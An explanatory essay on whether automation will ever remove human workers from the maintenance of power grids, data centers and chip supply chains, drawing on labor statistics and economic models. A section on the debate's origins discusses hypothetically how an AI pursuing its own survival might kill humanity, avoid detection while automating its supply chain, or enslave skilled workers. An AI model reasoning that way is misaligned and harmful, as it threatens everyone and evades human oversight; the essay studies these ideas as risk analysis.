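# Whether profit-driven automation stops short of removing humans from physical infrastructure

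## What keeps infrastructure running, and what the dispute is about

AI systems run on computer chips in data centers, which draw power from a grid. The data centers and the grid depend on chip factories, power plants, mines and transport. People build all of this and keep it working. As robots and AI systems improve, firms will hand more of that work to machines wherever that raises their profits. Whether they would ever hand over all of it is disputed.

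One side expects profit-driven automation to stop short of removing humans from physical infrastructure. On this view, machines take over the routine work, but people keep the rare and irregular jobs that machines do badly or too expensively, so AI systems depend on human labor for a long time, perhaps permanently. The other side expects robots to become cheap and versatile enough to do those jobs too. The answer matters for future wages. It also matters for catastrophic risk, because an AI system that needs human repair crews would harm itself by getting rid of them.

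### What maintenance consists of

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets standards for electrical equipment. Its vocabulary entry *maintenance* (2015) defines the term as all technical and management actions intended to keep an item working or get it working again. In practice, there are five kinds of maintenance work. Inspection checks for wear and damage. Planned servicing is done before anything breaks, and the IEC's *preventive maintenance* (2024) describes it as work to slow degradation and make failure less likely. Fault repair fixes a particular thing that has broken, while emergency restoration brings back a whole service after it has been lost, for example in a storm. Replacement is for equipment that is beyond repair.

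Much of the inspection on a power grid follows a fixed schedule. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires utilities to patrol their systems on foot, by car or from the air, which involves only a visual check. According to the CPUC's *General Order 165 Annual Reports by Utilities*, they must do this once a year in urban areas and in high-fire-threat parts of Southern California, and once every two years in rural areas. The CPUC's *GO 165* (2017) also requires a detailed inspection at least every five years for overhead transformers and every three years for underground ones. When inspectors find a defect, the utility must take "corrective action", which the CPUC defines as maintaining, repairing or replacing the equipment.

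Repair is less regular. *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*, a job profile from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes the work. Crews learn of a problem from remote monitoring, aerial inspection or a customer's report. They then test the line to find the cause, which may be a defective transformer, switch or voltage regulator. They reach it in a truck-mounted bucket or sometimes by climbing the pole, and they work close to high voltage. After storms they may travel to the damaged area and work long hours outdoors for several days in a row, in any weather. Apprenticeships last up to three years.

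A data center requires the same kinds of work at a single site. Software tracks temperatures, power draw and error rates, and technicians walk the halls to catch what the sensors miss, such as a slow leak at a coolant joint. They also change filters, service pumps and chillers, and test the batteries and diesel generators that take over when grid power fails. When a server goes offline, someone has to find the faulty part, such as a fan, memory module or cable, and replace it. If the whole building loses power or cooling, the staff must bring the equipment back in a safe order.

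AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing, lasts about five to seven years. An operator whose chips are evenly spread in age would therefore replace between a seventh and a fifth of them every year, and the supply chain that produces the new chips has its own machines to maintain.

These kinds of work differ in how soon anyone would notice their absence. If all crews stopped work tomorrow, storm-damaged lines would go unrepaired from the first day. A skipped inspection might do no harm for years, and the last working GPU might run for several more years if its power and cooling lasted.

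### The people who do it, and their pay

In May 2025 the United States had 6,086,190 workers in installation, maintenance and repair, about 3.9 percent of the 155.5 million workers counted in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Their median pay was $28.66 an hour, compared with $24.51 for all occupations. Their mean pay was $30.44 an hour, or $63,320 a year, which is below the mean of $69,770 for all occupations because that figure is raised by some very high salaries.

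Grid specialists earn well above the average for the group. The survey counted 131,070 power-line installers and repairers, with mean pay of $91,970, and 20,720 people who repair electrical equipment in powerhouses and substations, with mean pay of $100,760. General maintenance and repair workers, who number about 1.5 million and make up a quarter of the group, earn less, with mean pay of $53,780. They fix machines, mechanical equipment and buildings, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that they may be on call for emergencies.

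Six million is a poor measure of the labor that AI systems rely on. The group includes bicycle repairers and about 700,000 car mechanics. It leaves out the self-employed, as well as 757,220 electricians, whom the agency classes as construction workers.

### When a machine takes over a task

A firm that wants to maximize profit automates a task once the machine's cost per unit of work falls below the wage cost. The comparison has to be per finished job rather than per hour, because a robot and a person rarely get the same amount done in an hour.

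Suppose a repair takes a person two hours at $40 an hour. It costs the firm $80. A robot needs five hours for the same repair, at $10 an hour, which makes $50. The robot is two and a half times slower and the firm still saves $30 by using it. In symbols, if the person needs *h* hours at a cost of *w* an hour and the robot needs *m* hours at *r* an hour, the robot is cheaper whenever

*m* × *r* < *h* × *w*.

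With these numbers, the robot is cheaper until its hourly cost reaches $16 (five hours at $16 is $80). It would also lose its advantage if the cost of human labor fell to $25 an hour, because the person would then do the job for $50, the same as the robot. We therefore can't predict who gets the work from robot prices alone.

Forty dollars an hour is on the low side for maintenance labor, because an employer pays for more than wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts the full cost of an hour of installation, maintenance and repair work in US private industry at $48.79 in March 2026. Wages and salaries made up $33.41 of that, and the rest was benefits, which include overtime and insurance. At that rate the two-hour repair costs $97.58, and the robot that takes five hours would be cheaper if it cost less than about $19.50 an hour.

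The arithmetic depends on the robot finishing the repair to the same standard, with nobody standing by in case it fails. It also depends on the $10 covering everything the robot costs, including its purchase price spread over the hours it actually works. The cost of installing the robot, moving it or altering the site to suit it (the adjustment cost) is extra, and a firm will count that too before it buys.

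### Employed, cheaper, indispensable

People who argue about the future of maintenance work tend to conflate three claims: that humans still do a task, that humans do it more cheaply than machines, and that it cannot be done without humans.

People can go on doing a task long after a machine could do it for less, because the plant is old and awkward to convert, a contract protects the jobs, or managers have not got round to automating it. Employment forecasts are therefore weak evidence about whether infrastructure needs people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of power-line workers to grow by 7 percent between 2024 and 2034, against 3 percent for all occupations, and projects about 608,100 openings a year for maintenance workers as a whole. If those projections hold, utilities will still be hiring line crews in 2034, but that would not show whether the grid would fail without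 them.

Being cheaper does not make a person indispensable either. If the robot in the same repair cost $20 an hour, its bill would be $100 and the person's would be $80, so the utility would send the person. If that person were not available, the utility would send the robot for $20 more, and the lights would stay on.

People are indispensable to a task when no machine can do it, or when the machines that can are too few or too far away to take over before the equipment fails. AI systems depend on people only in these cases. "Depend" here means that the systems would stop running, at once or after a delay, if people stopped working.

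The $20 example assumes that the utility already has a robot in the depot, and much of the dispute depends on that assumption. If people are cheaper for the job, the utility has no reason to buy a robot, and if no utility buys one, perhaps nobody manufactures it. A small difference in price could then leave the grid with no machine for that repair, and really dependent on people until the missing robots were built. How long that would take depends on how many general-purpose robots (robots that can take on new tasks by instruction or learning) are already at work elsewhere in the economy, and on how quickly the equipment breaks down in the meantime.

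### How the question arose

The question came out of debates about whether an advanced AI might kill everyone. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, replied in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* that the AI would lose such a conflict too. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale.)

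His argument starts from the upkeep of today's machinery. AI systems need electricity, and people run the power plants and make replacements for the countless grid parts that break. The chips wear out within years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with steps scattered around the world and only a few key firms at each. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it through apprenticeship, and other organizations have struggled to copy it. An AI that killed the people who do this work would destroy the system that keeps it running.

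Heninger allows that a very capable AI might work all this out for itself. But it could not be sure without practice, and if it killed everyone first, it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Practice would expose it, since humans would notice an AI running its own chip production or its own grid much more easily than they would detect that it was lying about its goals. The AI might instead persuade or enslave the people with the right skills, but it would need all of them, in many countries. Heninger also concedes that his argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, because one without them might not care whether it survived.

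One reader of the forum copy of the post thought that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have secured its independence, since it would be unlikely to overlook such an obvious need. Another suggested that an AI with enough automated industry might have years to learn the remaining repairs, but expected the cheapest and quickest route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations. The fuel on hand would also last the data centers much longer once nobody else was using electricity. These replies seriously weaken the claim that an AI would fail as soon as the people were gone, but they do less to weaken the claim that it would fail eventually if nobody had prepared the machines to replace them.

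According to a related argument in the forum debates, an AI that cared about its own survival would turn on humanity only once it had robots to staff the data centers, power plants, chip factories, mines, trucks and road crews. That amounts to a fully automated economy in which people play no important part. On this view, such an economy may be possible without being economical, and pushing human labor out of it just so the AI could kill people safely would be expensive and risky, so the AI would do better to earn money and pay its own server bills.

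That argument works best if the AI has to bring about the automation itself, at its own cost and while people who might object are watching. If ordinary firms automate the same work because it is profitable, the AI bears none of the cost and there is nothing suspicious to notice. The outcome then depends on what firms find worth buying, so the cost rule becomes relevant to a debate that began with an AI's motives.

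In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The population includes its physical equipment, meaning the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. Under this definition, the AI systems must be able to expand as well as maintain themselves without people. Over a decade or two, the difference between these requirements shrinks, because a population that cannot make new chips will run out of working ones.

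Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI requires deployment as well as capability. She imagines AI systems that could run every part of their own supply chain, in a world where humans still build and maintain the power plants. If the humans died, the systems might struggle to build and deploy the robots they needed in time to save the grid, though she adds that they might find a creative solution. She considers the definition's dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects firms to race to automate as soon as the technology allows, which is partly why she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. She regards anyone who doubts that race as having a genuine and important disagreement with her about the future.

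Cotra expects an ambiguous transition with no clear dividing point, in which robots are common and AI systems do most of the research, but humans still do some tasks and nobody can tell how replaceable they are. In a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she proposed tracking the transition with weaker milestones: how many people a given population of AI systems needs, and whether those people must be experts or could be anyone with a camera and an earpiece following the AI's directions.

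## The case for a lasting human role: every task has to succeed

Timothy B. Lee, who argued against Cotra in that debate, expects automation to take over 95 to 99 percent of what a worker does now, mostly through simple, specialized machines such as an arm bolted to a factory floor or a self-driving truck. He thinks firms will keep hiring people to do the rest, such as carrying parts to the arm, unloading the truck, and fixing either machine when it breaks. A humanoid robot might fill the same gap, but Lee sees little reason to buy one while a simpler robot that does 90 percent of the task costs less, lasts longer and is easier to repair.

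The work left to people after firms have automated everything that is profitable to automate is also scattered. Some workers climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable, and others move through crawl spaces to connect it. If a product needs a material from a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine to do what the machines there can't. Nobody could gather all these workers in one place, which is part of why Lee thinks AI systems would need far more than a few thousand of them.

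Lee's confidence comes largely from robots he has covered as a reporter. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's sidewalk delivery robots at George Mason University. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects some mix of reliability, upkeep and thin margins. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. Both are good examples of machines spreading slowly, but not of machines failing to spread.

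Like Heninger, Lee thinks much of the skill in chip factories exists only in the workers' heads. If those workers all vanished, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there. Cotra answers that firms would already have trained AI systems on that skill, since automating those workers is profitable, or that the systems would learn well enough to recover it by trial and error.

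When asked for numbers, Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never arrives. Human hands heal, and he thinks perhaps no machine of steel and plastic will match them, but he expects that enough smart AI would eventually find a way around the problem. He concedes that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

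So Lee mainly forecasts a long delay. Economists have explained more formally why the last few percent of a job can matter so much, and some readers think this explanation supports a permanent human role.

### Multiplying the tasks

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up after cold weather made the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets, brittle enough to leak. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post on recent work by the economist Charles Jones.

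Suppose a product is worth *V* if everything goes right, and making it takes *n* tasks. Let *q*₁ be the share of the value that survives the first task, so that 1 means perfect work and 0 means a ruined product. After the first task the product is worth *V* × *q*₁. The second task preserves a share *q*₂ of that, and so on down the line, which gives

*Y* = *V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

If any *q* is zero, *Y* is zero, and neither flawless work on the other tasks nor doing more of them can make up for it. A small rise in *q*₁ increases output by that rise times *V* × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ, so doing one task better adds more output when the other tasks go well. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled workers end up in the same firms. It also means that automating one task with a better machine increases the gain from improving any of the others.

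### A repair in ten tasks

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb add machines to Kremer's model in *O-Ring Automation* (January 2026). In their model, a person has a fixed amount of time, so each task a machine takes over leaves more time for the remaining tasks. A hypothetical repair illustrates each of their three results.

The repair has ten tasks and is worth $1,000 if it holds. A technician has two hours for it, or twelve minutes per task. Assume that she has a 5 percent chance of making a mistake on a twelve-minute task, and that doubling the time halves that chance. Each task then succeeds 95 percent of the time. All ten succeed with probability 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the repair is worth $599 on average.

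Suppose a machine can do one of these tasks correctly 94 percent of the time. The technician is better at that task, but using the machine gives her more than thirteen minutes for each of the other nine. Her success rate on those rises to 95.5 percent, and the whole repair now succeeds 62 percent of the time, an improvement that comparing the two task by task would miss.

Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the return to automating others. As machines take over more of a repair, the technician has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better, so the next machine has to be better to replace the technician.

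| Tasks left to the technician | Minutes for each | Her success rate per task | Success rate the next machine needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 95% | 90.6% |
| 5 | 24 | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| 2 | 60 | 99% | 98.5% |
| 1 | 120 | 99.5% | 99.5% |

A machine that is right 91 percent of the time is good enough to do the first task, but it would have to be right 99.5 percent of the time to do the last one. This fits Lee's expectation that firms will automate most of a job quickly and then stop for a long while.

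The table depends on two assumptions that are often false. One is that the firm pays for the technician's full two hours however she uses them. That is reasonable if most of the cost is getting a trained person to the site. But if the firm could hire her for twelve minutes, the last machine would only have to match her 95 percent success rate. The other assumption is that a failed task stays failed. A machine that succeeds 94 percent of the time and gets a second try will succeed 99.6 percent of the time, which beats the technician with her two hours. This only works if the first failure is visible and harmless and the second try doesn't fail for the same reason. Reseating a loose cable in a data center might meet these conditions, but work on a live high-voltage line would not, because a mistake there can do serious harm.

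Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate tasks in bundles rather than one at a time. In a version of the example without wages or the technician's extra time, people succeed at each task 95 percent of the time, while a machine for any one task succeeds 99 percent of the time and costs $30 per repair. Putting a machine on one task adds only $25 to the average value of the repair. Machines on nine tasks add $269 and cost $270, while machines on all ten add $306 and cost $300. A firm that tested one machine at a time would buy none, even though the full set is profitable. Here automation is profitable only if it removes the last person, which is a problem for anyone who uses the O-ring model to defend human jobs.

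They also find that pay can rise in the tasks people keep. If machines do nine of the ten tasks, each with a 99 percent success rate, and the technician spends two hours on the last one, the repair is worth $909 on average, and nothing without her. The most a firm could afford to pay for her visit rises from $599 to $909 minus the cost of the machines. Whether she gets any of the increase depends on how many other people can do the last task.

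Radiology is the standard example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that medicine should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and their pay is higher. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) attributes this to the other tasks radiologists do besides reading scans. He argues that automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise its pay but automating all of them lowers it, which he expects to happen to Uber drivers.

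### Weak links in a whole economy

Kremer's model is about quality in a single production process. With his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, Jones has built a model of the entire US economy in which the quantity of each task matters instead. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write total output as

Y = (Σ aᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1.

*Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*, and *a*ᵢ is its importance. The full equation also multiplies everything by a general productivity factor. Either people or machines can do any task, and firms pick whichever is cheaper per unit of work, as in the cost rule for a single repair.

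The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one task with more of another. If one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the rest, firms use about 10 × σ percent more of it relative to the rest. When σ is below one, that increase is too small to offset the lower price, so the share of spending on that task falls. Such tasks are complements, and the scarce ones are weak links, which limit total output however much the others produce.

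Computers behave roughly like this. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but the share of US business income paid to owners of information technology has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labor. Most of those studies find values between 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as upper limits because the estimates also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines.

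With σ this low, even very large productivity gains in part of the economy raise GDP only modestly. If AI did a third of all work, measured by cost, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist reports a similar figure from Jones's published essay, a 19 percent gain from replacing half of all inputs. The same formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

The numbers look very different when machines do nearly everything. Take an economy with 100 equally important tasks, each producing one unit, and set σ at 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple. The equation becomes

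Y = 1 / (0.01/Y₁ + 0.01/Y₂ + … + 0.01/Y₁₀₀),

and output starts at 1. Let machines produce unlimited amounts in 99 of the tasks. Those 99 terms drop to zero, which leaves *Y* = 1/0.01 = 100. Output has risen 100-fold and can't rise any further, because people still do the last task at the old rate. But the other 99 tasks no longer need anyone. If people had been spread evenly over all 100, moving everyone to the last task multiplies its output by 100, and total output reaches 10,000 times its starting level.

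| Elasticity σ | Output with 99% of tasks unlimited | The same, with all labor in the last 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.3 | 7 times | 720 times |
| 0.2 | 3 times | 320 times |

The example exaggerates what lies ahead because it starts with people doing every task, while Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do about 81 percent of the tasks in US private business. It still shows that a weak link can hold back an extremely rich economy, and that nearly all of its income would go to the people working on that link.

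### What the past and the simulations show

Jones and Tonetti first use their model to estimate how much productivity growth the United States would have lost if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while the machines already in use kept improving as fast as they really did. Productivity here means output beyond what extra labor and capital explain, and it grew by about 1.2 percent a year in private business from 1950 to 2023. In the model, at least 87 percent of that growth would have disappeared, because the tasks that machines don't do soon limit output, even if machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do.

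The figure is sensitive to the model's assumptions and falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1. To find out which tasks firms had automated and when, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. In the model, machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that gap shrinks to 0.1 points and the result nearly disappears. In a January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called this estimate the key weak link in their results, and they then put the loss at "essentially all" of productivity growth.

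The figure, even as a rough one, doesn't obviously favor a lasting human role. By their estimates, machines did about a third of private business tasks in 1950, so the weak links then were mostly human work. Over the next 73 years, firms automated more than half of the tasks people had been doing.

They simulate the future with machines improving at two different speeds. In one simulation, machines improve at the pace they have kept across private business since 1950. Annual growth rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other, every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. These figures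 come from a March 2026 draft. In the slides for a talk Jones gave that May, growth in the faster simulation reaches 13 percent by 2040.

For each speed there are three possible endings: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. If people keep 3 percent, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at their tasks, and labor ends up with all the income.

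Jones and Tonetti chose the 3 percent to illustrate a possibility and did not derive it from data, so the permanent human role in this model is an assumption. At the slower speed, the three endings look the same for the next 75 years, so an economist in 2090 who saw steady growth and people still doing the hardest repairs could not tell whether those people would ever be replaced. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that are hard to automate, such as rewiring a renovated building, and expect people to do them "for at least several decades".

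### High pay is a reason to automate

In these models, people keep the last tasks and earn more and more for doing them, but every increase in their pay makes it more attractive to replace them. In the earlier two-hour repair, the robot was cheaper than a person paid $40 an hour if it cost less than $16 an hour. If pay rose 10,000-fold, as in the example with σ at 0.5, the person would cost $400,000 an hour, and the robot would be cheaper at anything up to $160,000. With σ at 0.3 the limit would still be about $11,500, high enough that almost any robot that could do the job would be worth buying.

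The ten-task repair has the same property. Improving the last task from 95 to 99 percent adds $25 to the value of the repair when people do the other nine at 95 percent, and $37 when machines do them at 99 percent. The gain is the same whether the improvement comes from a better technician or a better machine.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a related effect in a model where machines get better at a task as they collect data from it. When tasks are complements, firms direct capital disproportionately to the tasks with the least data, and the share of automated work only goes up. Pascual Restrepo's model, in which machines eventually take over all the work that growth depends on, belongs to the opposing case.

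High pay for a task can last a long time without leading to automation if no machine can do the task at any price, or if the task is so rare that the total wage bill stays below the cost of developing a machine, even at a high hourly rate. Pay also may not rise very far. When grid repair pays well, more people train as line workers, which holds wages down. That weakens the incentive to automate, but it also removes the large rewards that people doing the last tasks would earn under the weak-links model.

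The O-ring and weak-links models therefore give good reasons to expect full automation to be delayed, and pay to be high during the delay. Their case for a permanent human role is much weaker, because that depends on whether machines can do the last tasks, which the models leave open.

### The critics of the weak-links model

Coey (2026) also raises the reward for automating weak links. His first objection in a March 2026 blog post, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, is that researchers in Jones and Tonetti's model can't concentrate on whatever is holding up production, although real firms would have intense incentives to do so. The model instead has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey also doubts that numbers fitted to the last forty-odd years will hold once AI changes how research works. He suggests adding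 a stock of "digital workers" that grows with investment, which would directly ease the shortage of human labor.

Digital workers would help more with software, Coey's own example, than with a transformer on a pole, where the firm would still need a robot or a person. Another of his suggestions might strengthen the case for a lasting human role. The model treats people and machines as pure substitutes within each task, but in practice a technician with an AI assistant may get more done. If tools made repair crews several times as productive, repair would be less of a weak link even with the crews still in place, and firms would have less reason to replace them. Coey grants that proposing such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

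The March draft came out eighteen days after his post. It doesn't mention him, and it still uses a single stock of ideas. Its computer-speed simulation addresses part of his worry that the past is a poor guide, but it makes every machine improve faster and doesn't let anyone target the bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti do acknowledge, when they discuss freezing automation in 1950, that research effort would presumably shift as the set of tasks open to machines changed.

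The blog Bayesian Investor responds to a talk by Jones and to a later version of the paper, which sets the elasticity σ at 0.2. The blogger argues that the elasticity stops mattering to the labor question once the weak links are no longer human. Something, perhaps energy, will always be scarce, but a shortage of energy doesn't give anyone a job. On this view, the disagreement is entirely about when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. The blogger expects that around the end of this decade and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest simulation.

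The point about the elasticity is correct. When Jones and Tonetti's own model ends in full automation, output explodes however low σ is. The date has much less support. The blogger relies on METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. Those measurements come from work done on computers, and the blogger claims with little argument that the trend carries over to physical tasks. The post's only direct evidence is two papers on robot dexterity. Jones and Tonetti's historical data, however, end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, which is too early to show how general-purpose robots might affect the pace of automation.

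## The case for a lasting human role: comparative advantage and flexible labor

In the weak-links models, people keep working only while there are tasks machines can't do. Some economists argue that firms might still employ people even if machines were better at everything, because they would use the machines for more valuable work. Firms might also employ people where robots do the same work for less, because people are easier to hire for a week and then let go.

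### Chip design and pump repair

A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do the task than any other producer would. This can be true even if every other producer is better at the task. David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain trade between countries.

Suppose a company designs chips and also has to repair the pumps that cool its data center. Its machines and its staff can each do either job.

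| | Circuits designed per hour | Pumps repaired per hour | Circuits given up per pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose 100 pumps need repair every day, and the company has 100 hours of machine time and 100 hours of human time. If the machines do the repairs, they spend 50 hours on pumps and design 500 circuits in the other 50. The people design another 100, for a total of 600 circuits. If the people do the repairs, the machines can spend all 100 hours on design and produce 1,000 circuits. The company gains 400 circuits a day by giving the repairs to people, even though the machines repair pumps twice as fast.

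At $100 a circuit, each repair by a machine costs the company $500 in lost design work, so the company would pay a person up to $500 for the same repair. The person would want at least $100, because she could earn that by designing circuits for an hour. Her pay within that range depends on how many people compete for the repairs.

The economics blogger Noah Smith applied this reasoning to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour and a human doctor produces $200. The human should still see the patient if the same computing power could produce $2,000 in that hour doing electrical engineering. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but he thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs because a society that AI had made extremely rich could afford to pay a lot for whatever work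 people still did.

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), Maxwell Tabarrok argued from history that human labor would keep some value after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. Over the past three centuries, population growth and better transport have exposed less skilled workers to competition from many millions of people who are better at every job, yet the less skilled workers' incomes rose. Tabarrok's explanation was that a highly skilled person can't work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time, so someone else gets the assembly job. He expected AI systems to face limits too, and to specialize for the same reason. A month later, in *What About The Horses?* (2025), he gave comparative advantage a smaller role in this history and credited the rise in incomes mostly to better technology and more capital.

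Even if Smith and Tabarrok are right, the company in the pump example could operate without people, though using them is cheaper. Without them, the machines would repair the pumps, and the company would design 500 circuits a day instead of 1,000.

### The machines have to stay scarce

A machine repair is expensive in this example only because the company has a fixed 100 hours of machine time. Suppose it can buy more repair robots, as fast as its current machines, for $20 an hour including purchase, power and upkeep. Each robot repairs two pumps an hour, so a repair costs $10 and doesn't take machine time away from designing circuits. The company will now pay a person at most $10 for a repair, down from $500.

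She could go back to designing circuits for $100 an hour, unless the company can also add design machines for $20 an hour. In that case, competition will push the price of a circuit toward its production cost of $2, and her best option will be repairing pumps for $10 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in repair, since the figures in the table haven't changed. But if her reservation wage (the lowest wage at which she will take a job) is $15, a robot will do the work.

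The argument therefore holds only if machine time stays scarce relative to its best uses. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar condition from a model of AI and human firms. People remain worth hiring if their wages reflect both their productivity relative to AI and the cost of computing, and still match what they could get elsewhere. In that model, AI that firms can reproduce may lower wages without lowering employment.

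Steve Newman's reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objected that the principle rests on simplifying assumptions that stop holding when AI is strong enough. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Tabarrok's second essay pointed to the assumption that the number of workers is fixed. The reader estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while producing a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. A repair robot takes longer than 20 minutes to build and ship, but far less than 20 years.

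Smith stressed the scarcity condition when he reposted his essay in 2026. He claimed only that people could keep good jobs, and said one way this might happen is if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or laws restricting how much energy and land data centers use. But he also maintains that his argument holds however cheap computing becomes. He reasons that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the best use of an hour of AI time keeps growing more valuable.

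This reply only works if supply can't keep up with demand. If it can, firms respond to the high value of machine time by building more machines until one more hour is worth no more than it costs to produce. Smith gives one reason to expect supply to lag, a rule of thumb called Rock's law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But newer factories also produce chips with far more computing power, so the cost per unit of computing doesn't have to rise.

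A shortage of computing power would keep people in repair work only if robots needed a great deal of it to do the same job. Marc Bara assumes that they do in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025). Moravec's paradox is the observation that moving around and handling objects, which people find easy, are often harder for computers than mathematics. In Bara's model, people keep essential physical work permanently if computing capacity stops growing before it can replace them, or if no amount of computing can do the work. Otherwise they keep it until there is enough capacity, which takes 92 years in his numerical example.

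The 92-year figure seems to come from a unit error. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations per second, but then uses the same number as the capacity for a whole year, which has over 30 million seconds. Correcting only this error reduces the wait to about six years. He also assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of mental work, while the estimates he cites would allow a ratio as low as a hundred.

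*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also predicts that people's comparative advantage will lie in physical work and in work whose results are hard to measure, but describes both areas as shrinking. A shortage of robots seems a better reason than a shortage of computing to expect people to keep repair jobs for a while. If robot factories can't meet demand, the robots will go first to the customers who pay most, and people may keep repairing pumps until there are enough factories.

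### A task without a living wage, and the horses

The person who could get only $10 for a repair still had a task. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage implies some human labor stays valuable, but doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or what they will pay. One of Tabarrok's LessWrong readers argued that a person needs about 100 watts to stay alive and can't live on a wage that buys less, so an AI worker that runs on 10 watts could undercut any wage that keeps a person fed.

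Something like this happened to horses. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts numbers on the comparison. In a day, a horse can plow one acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it plows, and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing. A farmer with one of each and three acres to plow can have the horse plow one, freeing the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But if hauling those 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse's upkeep for the day, the farmer is better off without the horse.

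For a long time, people who predicted the end of the horse were wrong. Railways displaced competing coach services, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to reach the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In a 1915 sales booklet, a tractor maker told farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1960, the US horse population was 85 percent below its peak.

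Tabarrok thinks people are in a better position than horses were. He says engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, so horses had no niche left, whereas AI's lead over people varies widely from task to task. He also says that people can use new technology, which horses couldn't, and that the people who own AI systems will spend some of the profits on things other people make. Smith adds that horses lost out when city land and their owners' time became too valuable to use on them. The equivalent danger for people is that AI owners outbid them for energy, and he expects governments to prevent that.

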